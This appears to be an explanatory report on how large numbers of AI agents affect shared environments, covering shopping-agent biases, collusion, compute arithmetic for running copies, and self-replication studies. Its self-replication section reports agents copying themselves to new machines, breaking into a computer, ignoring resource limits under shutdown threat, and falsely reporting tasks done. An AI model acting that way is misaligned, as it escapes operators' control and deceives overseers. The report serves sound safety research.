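# How large numbers of AI agents change the environment they act in

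## AI agents, copies and shared environments

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and observing the result. Today's agents are usually built around a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue text, and can thereby answer questions, write programs and follow instructions. Because an agent is software, whoever runs it can copy it at little cost, and one trained model may run in thousands of places at once.

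Many AI agents together change the websites, markets, codebases and institutions they act on, so an agent that did no harm when its developer tested it alone may do harm when it shares them with many others. Some of the evidence comes from incidents and field measurements, and more comes from laboratory experiments, but a fair part of the subject is still untested argument.

### Model, agent and copy

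*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that runs in a loop, with results going back to the model. A program that sends one question to a language model and prints the answer is not an agent by this definition, because nothing comes back for the model to work on.

Suppose a customer asks for running shoes under $100. The model writes out a next step, such as searching a certain shop (plan). The software around the model, called the harness, turns that text into a real search (act) and adds the results page to the model's input (observe). The model picks a pair, finds that the size is sold out and tries another shop (repeat). Further software, called the scaffold, may add tools or a memory. By "plan", Reid and colleagues mean only that the system produces output that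 one would associate with planning if a person had produced it.

The loop lets an agent change course when something goes wrong. It also means that on every turn the agent takes in whatever other people or agents have put on the page.

The model is only the trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The model does nothing until it is run, which is called inference. An agent is a model running inside a harness. A copy is one running instance of an agent, with its own task and its own context, which is the instructions, messages and results available to the model at that moment. If a thousand customers each send an agent to buy shoes, they may be using a thousand copies that all run the same model.

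Ordinary products already run several copies of an AI model for a single user. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of the model Claude 4; Claude Code, which hands parts of a programming job to subagents; and Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel on the same task.

### What copies have in common

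Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they share everything they learned in training, including knowledge, blind spots, and habits in choosing between equally good options. Their tasks and contexts differ, and neither can access the other's memory unless someone connects them.

How much agents' similarities matter depends on how much their contexts differ. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In several of them, the contexts hardly differed. When 30 agents on the same model came online together to build a computer game, 18 gave their first branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents free to choose any subject for a short story repeatedly arrived at the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was told to make something impressive, over half of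 the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that computes images by following rays of light) or a compiler that could compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another throughout, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

These are laboratory results, and Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because their contexts will differ and not all of them will be Claudes. That seems right, but it helps less than one might hope, because contexts can overlap. Two customers' shopping agents have different instructions, but if both open the same product page, their contexts share the information that the purchase mainly depends on.

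The page is an example of a shared environment, which is anything that several agents act on and are affected by, such as a codebase, a market, a website or a message board. In consultations with companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that few organisations deliberately build systems of connected agents. Even without a designed connection, assistants working for different employees may interact through the documents, calendars and codebases those employees share.

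### One shopping agent, and then everybody's

We can picture an agent's situation in two ways. In the single-agent picture, one agent faces a world that stays as it was during testing. For example, the agent buys something from a shop, and the shop's products and prices are the same afterwards.

Most tests of shopping agents measure how well an agent works by itself, which is useful to know but doesn't depend on whether other agents exist. In the autumn of 2026, the payments company Visa told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that each agent made 15 shopping trips and that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the customer wanted or failed to ask.

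Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and randomised their positions, prices and ratings. All three models they tested in this way favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Telling an agent to ignore position did little to remove the effect.

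The size of this position bias can be calculated from the choice model that Allouah and colleagues fitted to the results, in which a product's chance of selection is proportional to *e* raised to the sum of its coefficients. For GPT-4.1, the top row adds 1.045 and the first column adds 1.122. With eight identical products, the top-left one therefore has a weight of *e*^2.167, or about 8.7, and the bottom-right one has a weight of 1. The eight weights add up to about 23.4, so the top-left product gets about 37% of purchases and the bottom-right one about 4%, compared with 12.5% each under an even split.

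This habit hardly matters to a single customer, since the products are identical. But if a million customers use the same agent, the seller at the top left makes about 370,000 sales and the seller at the bottom right about 43,000, solely because of their positions. The agent behaves as it did with one customer, but its habit now affects sales across the market, which gives sellers a reason to act on it.

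In an agent-rich environment, much of what an agent encounters is the work of other agents. A shopping agent may read a product description that a seller's agent wrote to appeal to buyers' agents. In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite a product's description using competitors' sales data. A single rewrite raised the product's market share significantly in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. A popular pair of shoes may be out of stock because other copies of the shopping agent, with the same preferences, bought them first. Demand can also shift suddenly when a model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from products in the bottom row to those in the top row, and market shares in the mock shop shifted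 accordingly.

Human shoppers have biases too, but *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that agents' biases are more uniform, because an agent repeats the same bias over millions of purchases and so gives sellers one predictable target instead of a diffuse one. It cites the Magentic Marketplace study, in which shopping agents favoured the first offer they received so strongly that speed of reply mattered 10 to 30 times as much as quality. The effect would be smaller if customers used many different models, since a seller's product cannot be in every model's preferred column. How much smaller is unknown, and the figures above come from 2025 models tested in a shop that had no product pages.

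Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask whether large numbers of agents searching on people's behalf, for a job or a partner, for example, might congest the places they search and cancel the gain from easier searching. They leave the question open and present no measurements.

AI agents do little shopping so far. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe had handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier, so the agents' share was roughly one dollar in two thousand. Wahba cites an analysis in which AI assistants accounted for under 1% of retailers' web traffic, and a poll in which 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task and 23% trusted it to handle the transaction.

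Sellers have begun to change the environment in which AI shopping agents act, even though there are still few such agents. In a survey of senior marketing leaders in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), 39% said they had already tailored product information, prices or offers to machines and agents. Amazon has blocked a Meta agent from its shop, and Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200.

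### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the source of the usual vocabulary for what can go wrong between agents. It sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objective.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same objective but fail to fit their actions together. The objective must be strictly the same. Members of a relay team may share one, but two runners who each want the gold medal do not. For example, a road is safe if all drivers keep left or all keep right, but not if some do each. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this with two copies of GPT-3.5, one with extra training on American rules for making way for an ambulance (pull to the right) and the other on Indian rules (pull to the left).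 Although each driver followed its rules correctly, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 in 40 without the extra training.

Conflict happens when agents with different but not wholly opposed objectives end up with a wasteful outcome, meaning that another outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. This definition covers wars and lawsuits, but also an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is a nuisance. If every diner had one, the restaurants would be fully booked by noon but half empty in the evening, and most people would have trouble getting a table, even though each assistant had served its own user as well as it could.

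Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, typically because the agents are supposed to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Economists studied the effects and, according to Hammond and colleagues, found that margins rose by 28% where two stations had a local market to themselves, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. These figures come from real markets rather than a laboratory, but they measure margins, and collusion is inferred from them. The algorithms were also much simpler than today's agents.

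*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) also applies the term outside markets, to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Anderson uses it because the agents coordinated in a test where each should have worked independently.

Better models may reduce some of these failures more than others. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion come from the agents' objectives, and a more capable agent may pursue its objective more effectively and do more harm to others. Hammond and colleagues also note that some group failures come from incompetence or from a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and have little to do with objectives. For example, a thousand copies of a model could all misread the same web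 page without any conflict or collusion.

### Why number matters

Hammond and colleagues point out in a footnote that software agents are easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the very large cost of training over millions of instances. A hypothetical training bill of $100 million, for example, comes to $100 per copy over a million copies, although each copy still needs computing power to run. The high cost of training also keeps the number of leading developers small. If current trends continue, the likely result is a great many agents running on a few similar models.

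The number of agents matters in six ways, which shopping agents can illustrate. First, more copies do more work, up to a point. A hundred copies can compare a hundred shops at once, but they will not find a price below the lowest one on offer. Second, agents adapt to one another. For example, sellers' agents rewrite listings for buyers' agents, which changes what the buyers' agents read. Third, agents add load, because a shop set up for people gets visitors that can check a price every second. Fourth, copies share faults, so one misleading label can deceive every copy that reads it. Fifth, agents may behave as a group in ways that none of them does alone, such as keeping prices up without any agreement to do so. Sixth, agents affect later agents, since developers may train the next model on reviews and product descriptions that agents write today.

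## What copying an agent costs, and how many copies can run

Once a company has trained a model, an extra copy costs only inference, mostly chips and electricity. A firm that wants a second accounting agent only has to rent more computing power, while hiring a second accountant means finding another person who has spent years learning accountancy.

### Paying for training once

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, training a leading model typically takes tens of thousands of GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), while running one instance takes a few dozen. Because the cost of training is spread over many copies, a developer can justify spending much more on it than anyone could spend on educating a single person.

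In the same analysis, from March 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI therefore has increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the computing power (or "compute") yields more than twice the output. They make two assumptions. One is that twice as much inference compute runs twice as many copies, which together do twice as much work. The other is that developers can trade training against inference. A better-trained model needs less inference for the same work, so a developer who cuts training compute by a factor of *x* can make up for it with *x*^*c* times as much inference compute. Erdil and Besiroglu put *c* at around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. It follows that

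output ∝ *I* × *X*^*c*

where *I* is inference compute and *X* is training compute.

Suppose a developer spends 10^26 operations on training a model and another 10^26 on running it. Doubling the inference compute doubles the output, because twice as many copies can run. If *c* is 1, doubling the training compute instead also doubles the output, because each copy gets twice as much done with the same inference compute. Doubling both then gives four times the output for twice the compute. If *c* were 0.5, doubling both would still raise output by a factor of about 2.8.

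Human economies have something similar, since twice as many researchers can find better methods for everyone. But nobody can copy a trained researcher, and Erdil and Besiroglu find the case for increasing returns much stronger in an economy where AI does most of the work. They sketch an economy in which agents make the chips they run on. When *c* is 1, every doubling of the stock of chips also doubles its growth rate, so the stock grows faster than exponentially. They call this a toy model with many unrealistic assumptions, such as chips that never wear out.

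The trade between training and inference also has limits, and in practice it works over only a few orders of magnitude. That is enough for the argument if developers increase both together, but at some point more training no longer improves the work, and no model can produce a token (a word or piece of a word) with less than about one operation. The calculation also assumes fixed prices, although a large increase in agents' output would probably lower its price. Twice as many copies may not do twice as much work, since they can duplicate one another's efforts.

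### How many copies one training cluster can run

When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. Two common rules of thumb are enough to estimate roughly how many copies can run. Let *P* be the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. Generating one token takes about 2*P* operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on one token takes about 2*P* operations to make a prediction and another 4*P* to work out how to adjust every parameter, for a total of about 6*P*. Training on the whole text therefore takes about 6*PD* operations.

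If training lasted *T* seconds, the cluster performed 6*PD*/*T* operations a second. At 2*P* per token, it can generate at most

(6*PD*/*T*) / 2*P* = 3*D*/*T*

tokens a second. The size of the model cancels out. A larger model needs more work per token, but its developer also needed a proportionally larger cluster to train it in the same time.

For example, if a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the formula gives about 5.2 million tokens a second. If each copy generates 50 tokens a second, which is several times faster than most people read, the cluster can run about 104,000 copies at once.

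This assumes the chips are as efficient in inference as in training, and they usually aren't. In training, they process long stretches of known text in parallel. In inference, a copy has to produce one token before starting the next, and the chips may spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Developers reduce this waste by letting many copies share one loaded set of weights. For example, if 30,000 GPUs trained the model and 30 of them hold one set, the cluster has room for 1,000 sets, and each has to serve about 100 copies to reach the total above.

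Long contexts further reduce the number of copies that can run. The model compares each new token with the ones before it, which adds computation, and every copy needs memory for its own context. Agents also tend to read much more than they write. Each token they read from a web page or file also takes about 2*P* operations, although the software can save and reuse some of the results when the same text appears again.

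Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion for each token. Each token therefore takes about a tenth of the compute it would in an ordinary model of the same size. Training compute falls by the same factor, so the reduction cancels out of 3*D*/*T*. But the chips still have to hold all 235 billion parameters in memory, which leaves less room for the copies' contexts.

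However, an agent waiting for a page to load or a program to finish uses hardly any computing power, so an operator can keep more agents open than the cluster could run at full speed. The table shows how much the result would change under some hypothetical assumptions, each taken separately.

| Assumption | Copies |
|---|---|
| The example as above | 104,000 |
| Training takes 50 days on twice as many chips | 208,000 |
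| Chips are a quarter as efficient in inference as in training | 26,000 |
| Each copy reads nine tokens for every token it writes | 10,400 |
| Each copy spends 80% of its time waiting | 521,000 |

The formula therefore gives an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. It also covers only the training cluster, but a developer may have other chips for inference, or may need the cluster to train its next model.

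### Fewer copies when each task takes more work

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a higher estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected a training cluster to be able to run "millions" of copies. The formula gives a million copies if training processes ten times as many tokens a day as in the example, or if each copy generates 5 tokens a second instead of 50.

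Ord thinks the number of copies could fall sharply. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have improved results by having a model do more inference on each task, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. If a new model needs a hundred times as much inference per task, Ord argues, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies as they could of an equally capable model that needs no extra inference.

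In the example, a copy finishes a 1,000-token task in 20 seconds, and the cluster finishes about 5,200 such tasks a second. If the task takes 100,000 tokens, the cluster finishes 52 a second. It can still run 104,000 copies at 50 tokens a second, but each copy needs over half an hour per task. To finish each task in 20 seconds, the developer would have to give each copy a hundred times as much computing power, and there would be enough for about 1,000 copies. Ord notes that it may be better to think of the copies as slower, and that the amount of work done per day falls by the same factor in both cases.

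This objection is compatible with the trade-off in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's essay, gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. By that rule, a hundredfold increase in inference improves performance as much as a 25-fold increase in pre-training. In Erdil and Besiroglu's terms, *c* is about 1.4, fairly close to their own estimate. The number of copies that can run depends on which way developers make the trade, because extra training uses compute once, while extra inference uses it on every task.

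They can also do some of both. Ord distinguishes inference for customers from inference during training, where a model may work at length on problems to produce answers that can help train the next model. The developer then pays for the long reasoning once, and the number of copies doesn't have to fall.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to a different essay by Ord, on the cost of inference, but its evidence also bears on how many copies can run. It accepts that the most capable models can be expensive to run when they first come out, and argues that the expense doesn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to do the same. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold over eight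 months, or about fivefold at a yearly rate. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year because of smaller models, shorter reasoning and better chips.

If that rate continued, it would cancel a hundredfold increase in cost within two to three years. The number of copies on one cluster would recover more slowly, because cheaper new chips don't increase the capacity of an existing cluster. Epoch AI also warns that the trend may slow, since there is probably a size below which models cannot be good general agents. It adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

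Ord's argument therefore applies best to the period just after a new capability appears. Relatively few copies may have the capability at first, and many more may have it a few years later. By then, developers may be using a newer model that is also expensive.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents run at once on its main internal platform. This doesn't include the copies of Claude that work for its customers. It is also a count of agents in use, whereas the formula gives the most a cluster could run.

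The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, 30,000 agents would cost about $675,000 an hour. Agents that run their own experiments probably need more compute than most, so Anthropic's actual bill is likely to be lower.

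### Copying until an extra copy earns nothing

If an agent costs $22.50 an hour to run and does work worth $50 an hour, its operator has a reason to start another. The economist Robin Hanson worked out where this might lead in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and his book *The Age of Em* (2016). Both concern uploads, which are hypothetical computer emulations of particular human brains. An upload could do the same mental work as the person it came from, and anyone with the necessary hardware could copy it.

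Suppose an upload earns $30 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run. Another copy would earn $25 an hour more than it costs, so someone makes one. The new copy competes for the same kind of work and slightly lowers the wage. Copying continues until the wage falls to $5, when another copy would earn only what it costs to run. Most uploads could refuse to be copied without changing this result, because a few willing ones could supply all the copies. Humans doing the same work would face the same wage, which might be too low for them to live on.

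This assumes that the copies are good substitutes for one another and for other workers. It also assumes that more hardware is available without a steep rise in its price, that demand for work grows more slowly than the number of copies, and that anyone who sees a profit in making another copy is free to make it.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for today's AI agents, because the weights of a leading model usually belong to one company, which may earn more by running fewer copies. Suppose the hourly wage is $30 minus $1 for every 1,000 copies, and each copy costs $5 an hour to run. Under free competition there would be 25,000 copies, each earning $5 an hour. A company that controlled all the copies would make the most profit by running 12,500, each earning $17.50 an hour, for a total profit of about $156,000 an hour. Rival developers, or a model of similar quality whose weights anyone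 can download, would push the result back towards Hanson's. Governments could also limit copying by law.

If chips were scarce, operators would bid against one another for them until running a copy cost as much as the copy earned. Copies would only break even, as in Hanson's argument, but there would be fewer of them and the owners of the chips would get most of the money.

Hanson's argument is still theoretical. An upload would also have to live on its wage, whereas the income from an AI agent goes to whoever operates it or sells access to it. But the incentive Hanson describes, to keep adding copies as long as each one covers its cost, applies to both.

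### Agents that copy themselves

In all of these calculations, someone decides how many copies to run and pays for them. An agent can also start copies of itself, which the literature calls self-replication. Some of this is ordinary, as when Claude Code starts subagents for parts of a programming job and they run on computing power that the user has agreed to pay for. The worry is about an agent that copies itself onto machines that nobody has given it. The number of copies would then depend on how much computing power the agents could get hold of, not on the operator's decision, and the operator could not stop them all by switching off its own machines.

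Whether such agents would multiply depends on how many working copies each one makes, on average, before someone shuts it down. If the average is 1.5, one agent leads to about 58 in the tenth generation. If it is 0.8, the line dies out after an average of five agents, counting the original. The average depends on both how often copying succeeds and how many times the agent can try, so quick defenders might contain an agent that usually succeeds, while one that usually fails could still spread if it goes unnoticed for many attempts.

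In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues studied whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since developed a larger set of tests, *RepliBench*. It divides self-copying into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on other machines, and keeping it running there. Agents attempt its 65 tasks, grouped into 20 families, in a closed environment, often with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors.

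AISI tested seven models on 20 families of tasks. The best model scored above 50% in 15 families, and in 9 when only the hardest version of each task counted. These scores measure how often at least one of ten attempts succeeds. That standard is lenient, because an agent that succeeds in 7% of single attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

The models were good at renting servers and sending cryptocurrency. They never passed the kind of identity check that banks use, and they had trouble getting weights past realistic security and setting up copies that would keep running. Some failures may not reflect a lack of ability, because models sometimes identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue, or reported that they had finished when they had done nothing.

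AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 families over a longer period. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would have to succeed at several of them in a row without being noticed. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only 13% of the time. So AISI treats failure on the separate tasks as evidence that a model can't copy itself in the real world, but doesn't treat success on them as proof that it can. The newest models tested are from 2025, and later ones would probably do better.

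Other researchers have tested the whole copying process at once. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) covers thirty models from eight families, each in a harness that let it run commands on a computer. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 32 systems these researchers have tested could make a working copy from start to finish.

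The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a harder test by Palisade Research, in which agents had to break into another computer that had a security flaw and start a copy there. The best success rate rose from about 6% to 81% in one year. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81%, but Claude agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, a model whose weights are public, instead. Any further copying would depend on Qwen's abilities. Agents that ran on Qwen from the start did copy their own weights. They don't need to steal those weights from a developer, since anyone can download them.

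Copying was the task in these tests, but Zhang and colleagues studied whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. They tested 21 models, with ten trials in each setting, on a cluster of servers that ran a service for outside users. The agent was one running instance of this service and could start more.

In one setting, the service had too many requests and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. Three instances in all were enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b all solved the problem in every trial. The Claude models never started more copies than necessary, but Qwen-2.5-72b started too many in all ten trials, for a total of 66 copies compared with 20 for each Claude model.

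Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test but told the agents not to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini made them in two trials instead of nine. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models all complied, but their own table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial. When they also told the agents that any agent that failed would be shut down and replaced, o4-mini made copies in three trials, and in two of those it made too many. They conclude that agents tend to disregard constraints when their survival is at stake. With ten trials per setting, a difference of one or two trials could easily be due to chance.

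In the other setting, an automatic process kept removing instances of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available. It could succeed by setting up a separate deployment that the process would not affect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in seven trials and started too many copies in seven, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in four and started too many in nine. Qwen-2.5-72b, the most wasteful model in the overload test, never started too many copies here, but it also never succeeded. An agent's restraint in one situation is therefore weak evidence of what it will do in another.

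Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a threat to the agent's survival. A simpler explanation is that the agent was instructed to keep the service running, and making copies was a sensible way to do that. Liu and colleagues, who report on the same experiment, describe a trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a new deployment that worked, saw that the old one was still shrinking, and set up another. In a different trial, Qwen3-32b tried to create the same deployment twice without checking whether the first attempt had worked. These agents seem to have missed that the job was done, but the extra copies would still take up capacity on a company's servers.

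The two reports give the same figures for this setting and count as one piece of evidence, but they disagree about Qwen3-32b, which can run with or without step-by-step reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report that it started too many copies in 70% of trials with reasoning and 40% without, while Liu and colleagues report the reverse. In the overload test, it made unnecessary copies in 80% of trials with reasoning and 100% without. In the other setting, whether reasoning went with more or less excess copying depends on which table is correct. Liu and colleagues tested newer models such as GPT-5.2 for other risks, but the self-copying results cover only models from 2024 and 2025.

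The agents in this experiment also had permission to start new copies, and they did not have to pay for servers, get past security or hide from anyone. Those that ran on closed models such as Claude and GPT-4o didn't copy any weights, which stayed with the developers. Each new copy was another instance of the software around the model and sent its requests to the same developer's servers, so the developer could have cut off all the copies at once.

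## When more agents get more done, and when they do not

In arguing for increasing returns, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that twice as many copies of an AI do twice as much work. This is nearly true when the copies do separate errands, since a thousand shopping agents can serve a thousand customers without dealing with one another, but it is much less certain when all the copies work on the same job.

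### Two limits on sharing a job

Suppose one agent would need 100 hours to write a program. It would spend 90 of those hours on pieces that many agents could write at the same time, and the other 10 on settling the design and fixing the assembled program, which extra agents can't speed up. Eighty agents would finish the pieces in just over an hour, but the whole job would still take them about 11 hours. They would be about nine times as fast as one agent, and no number of agents could be more than ten times as fast.

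Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program can run on several processors:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

where *p* is the share of the work that agents can split and *n* is the number of agents. If they can split only half of it, even a million agents are no more than twice as fast as one.

The law leaves out the time agents spend dealing with one another. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents form 45 pairs and 80 agents form 3,160. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) points out that this is the number of pairs that could communicate, and that the number that do may be much smaller. If all messages go through one coordinator, 80 agents need only 79 links, but the other agents may have to wait for the coordinator.

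The table applies both limits to the 100-hour program, on the made-up assumption that each agent spends six minutes communicating with every other agent.

| Agents | Pairs | Speed-up without communication | Speed-up with communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 435 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 9.0 | 5.3 |

Here 80 agents are hardly faster than 10, and slower than 30. The 80 agents work about 730 hours in total and spend over 600 of them communicating, while 10 agents work 109 hours in total.

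Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared the predictions of Amdahl's law with the results of teams of one to five agents. Each team worked on a small programming project with 20 parts. In the version that was easiest to split, 18 parts were independent, and in the hardest, 16 depended on one another. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, adding agents helped most on the easiest version and hardly at all on the hardest, as the law predicts. Teams using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the predicted maximum even on the easiest version, while teams using Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short.

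When the agents chose their own parts, the median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical team was slower than a single agent. Agents overwrote one another's files and started parts that depended on unfinished ones. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Choosing their own parts let fast agents take over work from slow ones, but this saved only about a second of waiting per round.

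### Searching for flaws together and apart

In the Anthropic study in which 18 agents gave their code the same branch name, agents also searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions, a shared forum and a virtual machine each. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. The group ran on the model Mythos Preview and found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a different section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

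The group found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents. However, the independent agents had instructions to search the projects' core directories, and about half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. If we count only flaws in the core directories, the group's rate falls to about 4.9 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable. The group's rate is still somewhat higher, even though this calculation includes the tokens it used on other code. But with one run of each method, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

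Much of the group's lead therefore came from its freedom to look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. An operator could give independent agents the same freedom, but copies that can't communicate might all look in the same places.

The coordinating group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens, so running both searches was worthwhile. The choice of model also made a large difference, since a coordinating group running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

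### Eighty agents building one game

Finding flaws suits a large group because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. In a second experiment, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game whose parts had to fit together. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code that become part of the main version when merged.

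The share of pull requests that were merged fell as groups grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and they closed few of them. The changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

Conflicts between agents increase in larger groups partly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Suppose each agent edits one file, picked at random from 200. The expected number of pairs editing the same file is about 0.2 with 10 agents and about 16 with 80.

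Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mainly because they kept to their own files, which avoided conflicting edits. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files often and merged most of their changes. Changing the instructions made little difference, even when Anthropic made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

All the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people and had baffling interfaces. The share of merged work therefore measures how well agents avoided collisions, but it is a poor measure of the quality of what they built.

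Agents can also create work for one another by agreeing too readily. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents now pursue shared goals for eight hours a day. When agents were discussing what they might ask people to do in the physical world, one suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, they had added buried time capsules around the world, environmental sensors, surveys of civic infrastructure and an analytics dashboard, and the project grew too large and failed. This is a field observation with no comparison group, so we can't tell whether a single agent would have done better.

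### Groups in which each agent knows a different fact

Several agents can read more than one agent can, but they have to tell one another what matters. Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study this problem in people. In these tasks, the facts that everyone has favour a wrong answer, and the facts that point to the right one are spread across the group.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City and East Town are well prepared, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel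 to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. The agents must combine these facts to see that they should go to North Hill.

On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 73% of the time when each had all the facts. When the facts were divided among them, they chose correctly less than 1% of the time before discussion and 23% after it. People did worse than the agents when they had all the facts (60%), but better when the facts were divided and they had discussed them (39%). Li and colleagues then tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Groups averaged 30%, compared with 81% for single agents with all the facts, and larger groups did worse. The agents could use a fact once someone had mentioned it, but they rarely tried to find out what the others knew. A simple set of rules for exchanging information helped substantially.

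Anthropic's version had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two investments, in 400 trials per model. For most models, a majority of the group voted for the right option in 17% to 36% of trials, while a coin toss would have been right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Most groups did worse than chance, but groups of Mythos 5 agents had a correct majority in about 85% of trials.

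For tasks like these, it is better to give one agent all the information if possible. A group makes more sense when the information is too long for one agent's context, or when it belongs to people who won't share it all with one agent.

### Varying the team and the task

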